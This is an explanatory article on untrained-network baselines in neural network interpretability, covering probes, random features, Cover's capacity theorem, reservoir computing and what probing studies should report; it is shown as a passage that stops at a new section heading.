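# Untrained network baselines for claims that training instilled goals or values

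## What an untrained baseline is and which claims it tests

An untrained baseline is a measurement repeated on a neural network that has not learned from data. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use it to check claims that training gave a network a concept, a model of the world, a plan or a preference. Such claims compare the trained network with the same network without training, but researchers often measure only the trained one.

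SynFlowNet is a network that designs candidate drug molecules step by step, using purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied a copy that had been rewarded in training for drug-likeness, a standard numerical score. A simple statistical model could predict a molecule's drug-likeness from the network's internal numbers with an R² of 0.586. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) The same procedure gave 0.581 on a network of identical design with random weights, so the first result doesn't show that training taught the network what makes a good drug. They now attribute the result to the network's design and to the way its input describes each atom.

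### Networks, weights and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small calculations. Its architecture fixes how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer, and which units feed which. Its weights are the adjustable numbers used in the calculations. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Before training, a program sets all the weights to random numbers, a step called random initialisation. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them.

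Activations are the numbers that a network's units compute for a particular input. An untrained network combines its inputs through the same operations as a trained network of the same architecture, so two different molecules will usually produce different activations, and a good deal about a molecule may be recoverable from them.

To find out what activations contain, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from them. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. The network's weights stay frozen, but the probe learns from labelled examples, sometimes tens of thousands of them, so some learning happens even when the network is untrained. An intervention goes further than a probe, because the researcher changes activations while the network is running and observes whether its behaviour changes.

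### The baselines

There is more than one way to take the training out of a network, and the choice decides which question the comparison answers.

| Baseline | What it is | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | A saved copy of the model at random initialisation | The architecture and the actual starting weights | Everything learned, including the size that weights reach in training |
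| Re-randomised model | Random numbers in place of the trained weights, with the same mean and variance in each matrix | The architecture and the size of the weights | Every learned value |
| Re-randomised model with trained embeddings | The same, except that the embeddings stay | What training stored about single words | Everything learned in the layers above |
| Shuffled weights | The trained weights in random order | The exact set of values | Their arrangement |
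| Noise in place of input embeddings | The trained network, fed a fresh random vector for each word | The trained layers | Any link between the text and the activations |
| Shuffled labels | The same data with the answers in random order | The inputs and the set of answers | The relation between them |
| Raw input | A probe on the input itself, with no network | Whatever the input gives away | All of the network's computation |
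| Base model | A language model after pretraining on text, before any fine-tuning | Everything pretraining taught | The effects of fine-tuning only |

The step-0 checkpoint and the re-randomised model are not quite interchangeable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built both for Pythia, a family of open language models, while testing whether a popular feature-finding tool can distinguish trained models from random ones. Their re-randomised models gave results closer to the trained model's than the step-0 checkpoint did, most visibly in the larger models. The researchers suspect this is due to the size of the weights, which can change greatly during training and affects how activations grow from layer to layer. If so, a gap measured only against the step-0 checkpoint may partly reflect a difference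 in the size of the weights rather than anything they encode.

Embeddings need separate treatment. In a language model, an embedding is the list of numbers that the network looks up for each token (a word or a piece of one) before the first layer. Trained embeddings already hold a lot of information, since words with similar uses tend to end up with similar numbers. Comparing the trained model with one that keeps its embeddings but has re-randomised layers shows what the trained layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists other variants, such as scrambling a single block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint, and recommends that researchers report which one they chose.

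*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes shuffling weights as an alternative to drawing new random ones. The damage from shuffling is easiest to see in a network with two inputs and two hidden units (units between the input and the output). Unit A computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), unit B computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is 3A − B. For the input (2, 1), A is 5, B is 1 and the output is 14.

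Swapping the two units consistently moves B's incoming weights to the first position and A's to the second, and swaps the outgoing weights 3 and −1 as well. The output is still (−1 × 1) + (3 × 5) = 14. It will match the original output for every input, because the network adds the same two terms in the other order. If only the incoming weights are swapped, the output drops to (3 × 1) − 5 = −2.

Shuffling individual entries breaks up the units. The incoming weights form a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). Reordering its four numbers into rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1) makes the first unit give 0, the second give 5, and the output −5. The matrix has the same mean and variance as before, but the network no longer computes the original function.

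A consistent swap is therefore a useful check, but not an untrained baseline. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to read a small network's printed weights and name the task the network had learned, and included both swapped and untrained networks. A swapped copy computes exactly what the original does, so a sound reading should give the same answer for both. An untrained network has learned no task, so naming one would show that Claude was guessing. Claude identified all 10 untrained networks as untrained.

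Another baseline replaces the input embeddings with noise but keeps the trained layers unchanged. Each occurrence of a word gets different noise, so this baseline shows what a measurement returns when the model has no information about which words are in the text.

Shuffled labels take little compute, but they are often too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) explains why for networks that solve equations of physics. Shuffling a quantity across points in space destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity beats the shuffled baseline. An untrained network is much harder to beat because it also computes many smooth functions of space and time. *PhysSAE* runs its whole analysis on a set of comparison networks, five of them untrained, and attributes a result to training only when the trained network scores above the 95th percentile of the comparison networks.

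The raw-input baseline leaves out the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisited a study in which probes could predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. On two datasets of number comparisons, a classifier trained only on the letters and words of the statements reached 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score on those datasets is poor evidence about the model. But when the text classifier was trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, which is chance, while the published probes reached 97%.

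Although the base model has been trained, it belongs in the table because many claims about values concern fine-tuning. For those claims, it serves as the untrained baseline because it has not been fine-tuned.

### How the comparison entered interpretability research

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested which training task teaches a network the most grammar. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word, on translation, language modelling and other tasks, and then trained probes to label words with their parts of speech. They included LSTMs with random weights as a baseline, and these scored only a few points below the best trained network.

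Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes were memorising, because a probe trained on enough labelled sentences can identify the nearby words and output the tag that went with them in training. They tested this by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks gave better results on grammatical labels but worse results on word identity, so they must have contained some other information that the probes could use.

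Weeks later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the same comparison to images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for a classifier's answer. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output downwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps even with no trained weights left. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM did change. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A reader could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks had been replaced, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original's.

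A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. Such networks can only memorise the labels, and these did so for more than 95% of the training set while doing no better than chance on new images. An explanation that looks much the same for one of these networks and for a network trained on the correct labels cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

Some maps survive randomisation because of the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter of weights across the picture. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are switched on. That pattern is constant across an even patch of the picture and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even when the filter is random. Ordinary edge-detection software, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to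 those of the failing methods. Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with two ways of drawing the random weights, but a follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), cautions that the randomisation technique can affect the outcome.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to test how much a probe can learn by memorising. A control task uses the same network but gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag for the probe to learn. Knowing English doesn't help, so the probe has to memorise the tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For one layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3%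 and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's extra 0.1 percentage points on parts of speech may come only from its larger capacity to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks, which give each word one fixed tag, remove the ambiguity of real language and can be fairly trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially on a randomly initialized model, so this accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. A control task therefore can't replace an untrained network. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, lists six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, causal tests and repeats across random seeds, but not comparison with an untrained network.

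### Measuring the gap

"Almost as good as the trained network" needs a number. Let T be the trained network's score, U the mean score of several untrained networks with different random seeds, and M the best possible score. Then:

gap = T − U

share = (T − U) / (M − U)

The share is the trained network's gain over the untrained score U, divided by the gap between U and the maximum score M. Garg uses nearly the same ratio, but replaces U with the raw-input score and, where it can be estimated, uses the best score the full input allows instead of a perfect one. This second change matters when a perfect score is impossible. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the share rose from 0.78 to 0.82 because the best attainable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The drop in R² alone would have suggested that the network was failing. The calculations below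 use a perfect score for M, so they may understate the share.

Zhang and Bowman trained probes on all their labelled sentences, on 10% of them and on 1%. The labels were either 45 part-of-speech tags or 1,327 "supertags", which describe a word's role in the structure of its sentence. The worked example below uses their figures for the first layer of their bidirectional language model, which was trained on 63 million sentences, and for the mean of two untrained networks.

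| Labels | Probe's training data | Untrained (U) | Trained (T) | Gap (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.75 | 96.7 | 2.95 | 0.47 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.55 | 96.0 | 5.45 | 0.58 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 0.80 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.35 | 93.0 | 7.65 | 0.52 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 | 0.57 |
| Supertags | 1% | 61.45 | 83.9 | 22.45 | 0.58 |

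The trained network's three-point lead is almost half of the roughly six points it could have gained. With less data for the probe, the gap widens for both kinds of label, which fits the memorisation explanation. The share of available points gained rises steeply for parts of speech and hardly at all for supertags. In the 1% row for parts of speech, comparing the trained network only with the untrained one slightly overstates its gain. Looking up each word's most common tag scores 81.8% there, well above the untrained network, and using that score as the floor lowers the share to 0.71.

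The share becomes unreliable when the untrained score, U, is close to the maximum. If U is 0.99, random variation of 0.005 is half of the 0.01 left between U and the maximum of 1.

How many untrained networks are enough? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test: run the same analysis on B random networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, add one to the count, and divide by B + 1. The result is a p-value, roughly the probability of so high a score if the trained network were just another random one. With two random networks it cannot go below 1/3. With 20 it can reach 0.048, and with 100 it can reach 0.0099. (Two seeds can still be informative. Zhang and Bowman's pair differed by a tenth of a point on the first row of the table, against a gap of three.)

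The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model, using 100 copies with random weights. At every layer of the trained model, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer, although the difference grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only in the middle layers.

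### What ties and gaps show

In the drug-design case, the gap is 0.005 and the share is about 1%. That is a tie, so the measurement gives no reason to credit training with the result. The trained network may still have learned something, because training adjusted how SynFlowNet chooses the next step in building a molecule, and a probe for drug-likeness doesn't measure those choices. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the related point that when a linear probe fails to find a property, this shows only that the probe could not read it at the location tested.

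A probe can also score about the same on two networks while relying on different information. Hewitt and Liang compared the second layer of ELMo with an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe could rely on word identity far less in ELMo, so it must have used other information there. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, accuracy also differed, at 84.5% for ELMo and 79.9% for the untrained network.

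A gap between the trained and untrained networks supports the stronger conclusion that training changed what a probe can read, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. If B's outgoing weight in the two-unit network is zero, B still computes x₁ − x₂ whenever that is positive, and a probe can read it perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on B. An intervention would reveal this, since changing B would not change the output.

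Interventions also need an untrained baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that existing methods that use interventions to match a network's internals to a proposed algorithm can in general produce explanations for random networks too.

### Four kinds of claim

How far an untrained baseline can go depends on what X is.

Claims about features are the simplest to test. A claim of this kind is that a network's activations encode some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. Researchers can apply the same probe to a random network's activations on the same inputs and compare the results directly.

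A world model is an internal representation of the state or rules of whatever the data describe, such as the position on a game board when the network sees only a list of moves. For claims about world models, the raw input is as important a baseline as the random network, because some of the state may follow from the moves by simple counting, and random layers can pass that information along.

A claim that a network plans has two parts, that it works out future steps and that those steps influence its present one. Researchers can test the first part by comparing a probe's results on the trained network with its results on an untrained one. Testing the second part requires an intervention, which makes the baseline harder to define because an untrained network has no skilled play to disrupt.

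Claims about goals or values concern what a network's behaviour aims at, which researchers mostly infer from its choices, such as which way an agent turns or which of two outcomes a language model picks. An untrained network also makes choices, if only in the sense that one output always scores highest, so researchers can apply the same method to it. If the method finds a coherent goal in the untrained network too, finding one in the trained network is no evidence that training instilled it. For language models, it also matters whether the claim is about pretraining or fine-tuning. A preference that is absent at step 0 but present in the base model came from pretraining, regardless of what fine-tuning was meant to teach.

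## How much a simple readout can extract from a random network

Probes often succeed on untrained networks because random layers pass on much of the information in their input and mix it in many nonlinear ways. A readout, a trained output layer on top of a frozen network, can then add up the useful mixtures. Three units are enough to compute exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No weighted sum of the two inputs can compute it, even with a threshold. Suppose a network has the units A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), B = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and C = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

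| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | (2A + 4B − C) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three units, and it matches exclusive-or on every row. A readout with other weights could compute "and" or "or" from the same units. Many other choices of A, B and C would have worked too. The rule is in the readout's weights, which come from labelled examples.

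### Random features

The general theory came out of an attempt to save computing time. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, wanted a faster version of kernel machines, which make predictions from similarity. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how alike two inputs are. A kernel machine's prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the m training examples:

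f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₘk(xₘ, x)

With half a million examples, training such a machine could take days. Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with K random cosines:

zⱼ(x) = √(2/K) · cos(ωⱼ · x + bⱼ)

A program draws every frequency vector ωⱼ and every shift bⱼ (between 0 and 2π) at random and never adjusts them. To see what the features preserve, multiply the same cosine for two inputs x and y:

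2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·y + b) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b)

The second term averages to zero over the random shifts. The first term depends only on the difference between x and y. If the frequencies come from a standard normal distribution, it averages to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the Gaussian kernel. The dot product of the two inputs' features therefore estimates their similarity.

The estimate is an average of K random terms, so its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. For two inputs one unit apart, the Gaussian kernel is 0.61. An estimate from 100 features is typically off by about 0.08, and one from 10,000 features by about 0.008. Rahimi and Recht also proved that the estimate is accurate for all pairs of inputs in a bounded region at once if K grows roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

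Replacing k(xᵢ, x) with z(xᵢ)·z(x) turns the kernel machine's formula into a linear readout, w·z(x), where w = c₁z(x₁) + … + cₘz(xₘ). A linear readout from enough random cosines can predict whatever the kernel machine can, nearly as well. On Adult, a classification dataset with 32,000 examples, a readout from 500 random cosines misclassified 14.9% of test cases, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel machine.

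A theorem in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008) covers cosines and other random features. Let φ(x; w) be a feature with |φ(x; w)| ≤ 1, whose random parameters w have probability density p(w). Suppose the target is a weighted combination of all possible features, where feature w has weight α(w) and |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w) for every w. C limits how heavily the target can depend on features that are rarely drawn.

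Now draw K features and give the k-th one the weight α(wₖ) / (K·p(wₖ)). Dividing by p(wₖ) makes up for the rarity of some features, so the weighted sum equals the target on average over draws. No single term is larger than C/K, so one unlucky draw can't do much damage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error is at most

(C / √K) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

For 95% certainty, the second factor is about 3.45. About 1,200 features then guarantee an error of 0.1 or less for a target with C = 1, and a target with C = 10 needs about 119,000 features for the same guarantee. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer features may be enough in practice.

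For cosines, the condition on C means that the target must be smooth enough. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and the strength of the target's waves must fall off with frequency at least as fast as the density from which the program draws frequencies. Given enough width, a linear readout can recover any such target from features drawn before anyone chose the target.

Ordinary random networks behave in much the same way when they are very wide. Each output is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, one per hidden unit, and such sums approach a normal distribution. In the limit of infinite width, a random network is a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The architecture and the initialisation scheme fix the covariance between those values, which serves as the kernel. For example, in any very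 wide layer with normally distributed weights and units that set negative sums to zero, two inputs at right angles produce activations with a cosine similarity close to 1/π, or 0.32. A linear probe on such a layer is in effect a kernel machine whose similarity measure comes from the architecture.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, cite this limit as one reason why a high probe score is weak evidence. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a small two-layer network. They then fit a linear readout to recover the original pair from the network. For untrained networks, the readout's R² rose with width and was close to 1 at about 100 units, where training no longer improved it. Two numbers are easy to recover, so a probing study should expect 100 units to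 be toward the low end of the width needed. Trained and untrained networks still differed in how much of their activity the two numbers accounted for, which a later section covers.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A probe with enough weights can also fit labels that follow no pattern. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used an exact count of the labellings that a linear probe can fit. For m points in N dimensions in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent, there are 2ᵐ ways to give each point one of two labels. The count, L(m, N), is the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate without error. Such a hyperplane is a linear probe with N weights and no constant term.

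Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so L(m, N − 1) of the old labellings allow it. This gives

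L(m + 1, N) = L(m, N) + L(m, N − 1)

and, after repeated substitution,

L(m, N) = 2 × [(m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose N−1)]

The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings for four points in a plane. It gives the following results in 512 dimensions, a modest width for a language model.

| Labelled points | Share of labellings that a 512-weight probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
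| 512 | All |
| 950 | 99.2% |
| 1,024 | Half |
| 1,100 | 1.1% |
| 1,200 | About 2 in 10 million |

The share of possible labelings that a linear classifier can fit drops steeply around two points per weight, which Cover proposed as the classifier's natural capacity. If the points first go through fixed nonlinear functions, this share depends on the number of functions but not on which ones are used, provided the outputs are in general position. A trained layer and a random layer of 512 units can therefore both support a perfect fit to any 512 labels, so accuracy on the training examples can't distinguish them. Real activations may not be in general position, for instance when the same word produces the same activations twice but has different labels.

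Held-out accuracy, measured on examples the probe did not see in training, can detect memorisation, because a probe that perfectly fits random labels will still be at chance on new ones. In 1965, Cover also examined how often the training labels determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels disagree about it. For a randomly chosen separable labelling, the probability of ambiguity is L(m, N − 1) / L(m, N). With 512 weights, it is 95% at 1,024 examples and still 11% at 5,120. Cover concluded that ambiguity is likely unless the number of training examples exceeds the capacity. The calculation leaves out the natural clustering of categories, which usually makes real problems easier.

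A high held-out score does not show that the network learned anything. The guarantee in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* covers unseen examples and holds for untrained features. A probe that does well on new data has found a real regularity, but it may have learned that regularity from the labels while the network contributed only random features. A probing study therefore needs an untrained network baseline to test for this possibility, as well as held-out data.

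### Random networks with a memory

The networks described so far receive their inputs all at once. A recurrent network receives them one at a time and updates its state with each one, so the state could in principle carry information about past inputs. Two groups independently found that, for many tasks, it is enough to train only the readout and leave the recurrent weights random. This approach is now called reservoir computing, after the fixed random network, or reservoir.

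Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, used the update rule

x(n + 1) = tanh(W_in u(n + 1) + W x(n))

where u(n) is the input at step n, x(n) is the list of the N units' activations, and W_in and W are fixed random matrices. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the activations, which Jaeger passed through another tanh. Linear regression finds the output weights in a single calculation.

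For this to work, the state has to depend on the inputs and not on how the network started. Jaeger called this the echo state property, meaning that the full history of inputs uniquely determines the present state. Two copies of the network that start in different states and receive the same inputs will then converge. This is guaranteed if W shrinks every vector. If it shrinks them by at least 10%, the difference between the two copies falls below 0.6% of its original size after 50 steps.

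The inputs, as well as the weights, determine whether a network's starting state has a lasting effect. A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 has two stable states when the input is zero, and it stays in whichever one it is in, so the effect of its starting state is permanent. If the inputs stay between 3 and 4, the effect of the same unit's starting state fades.

Networks with the echo state property also have fading memory, meaning that an input from long ago can still affect the present state, but by less and less as time passes. To know the present state to a given precision, one only needs to know the recent inputs to a similar precision.

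The network in Jaeger's first example had 100 units. Ninety-five percent of its recurrent weights were zero, and the rest were 0.4 or −0.4. The input was a sine wave, and the target was half its seventh power, a much more sharply peaked wave. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 and fitted the readout to the rest. The mean squared error on a test was 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The seventh power of a sine is a sum of four sine waves, at one, three, five and seven times the original frequency. Tanh units that receive a sine wave produce these odd multiples, so the readout only had to combine them in the right proportions.

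In *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002), Maass, Natschläger and Markram used a biologically inspired reservoir, a simulated circuit of neurons that add up incoming pulses and fire when the total crosses a threshold. They called the model a liquid state machine and compared it to a pool of water into which someone drops pebbles. The pool always settles back to the same flat surface, but until then its ripples carry information about when and where the pebbles fell. In their simulations, the more two input pulse trains differed, the further apart the resulting states were.

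They also proved that, under idealised conditions, such machines can approximate any rule that has fading memory and does not itself change over time, if they have two properties. The reservoir must respond differently to different input histories, and the readout must be flexible enough to turn the reservoir's states into the desired outputs. The theorem does not apply directly to linear probes, because it is about a whole class of reservoirs and readouts, and the readouts in the simulations were themselves populations of spiking neurons.

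### A fixed total

The usual measure of how far back a linear readout can recover a network's inputs is linear memory capacity. Researchers feed the network independent random inputs, train one readout to recover the latest input, another to recover the one before it, and so on, then add up the R² values over all delays.

A reservoir of three linear units is small enough to work out by hand. At each step, every unit multiplies its previous value by a fixed factor and adds the new input. Let the factors be 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and write u₀ for the latest input, u₁ for the one before it, and so on. Then

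x₁ = u₀

x₂ = u₀ + 0.5u₁ + 0.25u₂ + 0.125u₃ + …

x₃ = u₀ − 0.5u₁ + 0.25u₂ − 0.125u₃ + …

To recover the input from two steps back, cancel the terms in u₀ and u₁:

2(x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁) = u₂ + 0.25u₄ + 0.0625u₆ + …

If the inputs are 3, 1 and then 2, with only zeros before them, the units hold 2, 3.25 and 2.25, and the readout gives 2 × (5.5 − 4) = 3, which correctly recovers the first input. If a 4 had also arrived two steps before the 3, the readout would give 4 instead of 3, because it also adds a quarter of that older input. For independent inputs with a mean of zero and equal variance, the best R² at each delay is as follows.

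| Steps back | R² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.059 |
| 5 or more, added together | 0.008 |

The exact values add up to 3, the number of units, and no choice of factors could give a larger total. If each target is represented as an arrow of length 1, its R² is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the space of all weighted sums of the activations. With N units, this space has at most N dimensions. Independent inputs are uncorrelated, so their arrows are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, each dimension can then contribute at most 1 to the sum of the squared shadow lengths, so the R² values for all targets add up to at most N.

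For linear networks, the capacity is exactly the number of linearly independent vectors in the series W_in, W·W_in, W²·W_in and so on, which is 3 in the example. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* (2024) notes that many published measurements contradict this result. Rounding could be part of the reason, since even in the three-unit example an input from 20 steps back shrinks to about a millionth of its original size.

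The geometric argument also holds when the targets are products and powers of past inputs, as long as the targets are uncorrelated with one another. The measure extended to these targets is called the information-processing capacity. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* (2024) builds the targets from products of Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. *Deriving task specific performance from the information processing capacity* (2022) gives the capacity for each target as 1 minus the ratio of the best linear readout's mean squared error to the target's mean square. This ranges from 0 for a useless readout to 1 for a perfect one. The total over any set of uncorrelated targets is again at most N. It reaches N over a complete set of targets if the network has fading memory and no unit is a weighted sum of the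 others.

Nonlinearity therefore reduces a network's memory of its inputs. A unit that outputs its input u has a capacity of 1 for the target u and nothing for anything else. A unit that outputs u³ has a capacity of 0.84 for u and 0.16 for the polynomial (5u³ − 3u)/2. A random network with strongly nonlinear responses lets a readout recover more complicated functions of its inputs, but makes the inputs themselves harder to recover.

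A simple readout can extract the same total from a trained layer of 1,000 units as from a random one, as long as none of the trained units is redundant. Training changes which targets the readout can recover and how well. For a particular concept, the untrained score is the share of the total that the concept already gets from the architecture, and the gap between the trained and untrained scores is how much training shifted to it.

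The limit of N assumes unlimited data. In a small sample, the scores are too high. For example, 512 weights fitted to 1,024 examples of pure noise give an R² of about 0.5 on those same examples.

### Targets that resist

A random layer may need impractically many units before a simple readout can recover a target. Suppose there are 20 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of ten of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, and the resulting products are all uncorrelated. If the random weights treat the inputs alike, each product has the same expected R². The R² values for all the products add up to at most the number of units, so with 1,000 units the expected R² for any one product is at most 1,000 / 184,756, or about 0.005. An expected R² of 0.5 would take at least 92,378 units. A network built or trained for the purpose, however, could compute the product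 with nine successive multiplications. Random features are therefore a poor explanation when a probe reads a property of this kind from a trained network of ordinary width.

Discontinuous targets cause a different difficulty, because the waves that make up a sudden jump weaken only in proportion to 1/frequency, while a normal distribution produces high frequencies extremely rarely. Leaving out a constant factor, C would have to be at least 75 to cover frequencies up to 3 and more than 130,000 to cover frequencies up to 5, and no finite C covers all frequencies. Random cosines can still approximate a jump as closely as one likes, but the guarantee about how fast the error falls no longer applies.

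Rahimi and Recht tested random features on Forest Cover, a dataset with 522,000 examples. A readout on 5,000 random cosines misclassified 11.6% of test cases, compared with 2.2% for an exact kernel machine. They also tried random features that lay randomly shifted grids over the input space and record which cell each input falls into. With 50 such grids, the error was 2.2%. They attributed the difference to the grids preserving which inputs are close together, which helps when the classifier has to memorise many individual cases. Both sets of features were random, so a poor score on one kind of untrained network doesn't show that a target requires training.

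Small architectural details can also affect what a linear readout can recover. In Jaeger's network, tanh is symmetric around zero and the units have no constant term, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every activation. The square of the input keeps the same sign. Its correlation with every activation is therefore zero, and no linear readout can recover any of its variation, although the same network handles the seventh power almost perfectly. Adding a random constant to each unit would remove this limitation. An untrained baseline should therefore match the trained network even in small details like this one.

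A network with fading memory cannot answer some very simple questions, such as whether a certain signal has ever occurred, because the answer may depend on an event arbitrarily far back. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, avoid this limit because they can directly access any earlier token in their context. They are still subject to the limit on total capacity, which holds for any layer of N units.

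They also have trouble when a task requires several steps of exact computation. In Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, one experiment trained only the readout of a random transformer with 1,024 units per layer. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. The readout got 47.9% of its training examples right and 0.4% of the test examples, where guessing would get about 0.5%. It had memorised nearly half of the training set and learned nothing that carried over. On judging whether a string of brackets was balanced, a readout alone reached 92.3%. (The picture changes when the input embeddings are trainable too, as the next section describes.)

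A readout's success is not evidence that the network uses the extracted information. In the three-unit reservoir, no unit holds the input from two steps back, and the combination that recovers it, 2(x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁), has to be built outside the network. Maass and colleagues treated this separation between readout and network as an advantage, because several readouts can extract different information from one reservoir at the same time without disturbing it.

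### What a probing study should report

The main theorem in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* puts the relevant quantities in one expression. The readout's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by an amount that is at most proportional to

C · (1/√m + 1/√K)

where m is the number of labelled examples, K is the number of random features, and C now also limits the size of the readout's weights. A score on an untrained network depends on all three, and so does the gap between it and the trained network's score.

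Width is the easiest property to report, but a single width can mislead. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a comparison at a very small width would have favoured the trained network, while one at 100 units would have shown a tie, and both results would have been correct. Where practical, researchers should measure untrained networks at several widths and plot the scores. They should also state how many units are linearly independent, because redundant units add no capacity.

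The number of examples can matter more than the width. With 400 examples and 10,000 units, the bracket in the expression is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Quadrupling the units would reduce it to 0.055, while quadrupling the examples would reduce it to 0.035. In Zhang and Bowman's comparison, the trained network's lead on parts of speech was several times larger when the probe had little labelled data. Readers therefore need the number of examples to interpret a reported gap. It also helps to report the ratio of examples to probe weights, since below about two to one a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels.

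The third item is the probe's capacity. For a linear probe with two labels, capacity is roughly the width, but it grows quickly once the probe can combine activations. Cover's count also applies to a probe that uses squares and pairwise products of activations. With 512 activations, such a probe has 131,841 weights and can fit every labelling of that many points in general position. If such a probe scores well on both the trained and the untrained network, a linear probe may still find a gap between them.

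Most researchers also limit a probe by penalising large weights, which has a similar effect to a small C. This is sensible, but it can bias the comparison against the untrained network. Its activations may be much smaller than those of a trained network, so a readout needs larger weights to extract the same information and incurs a larger penalty. The untrained network then scores lower only because of its scale. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting the probe removes most of this problem. Choosing the penalty strength separately for each network, using held-out data, removes much of the rest.

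## Transformers whose inner weights are never trained

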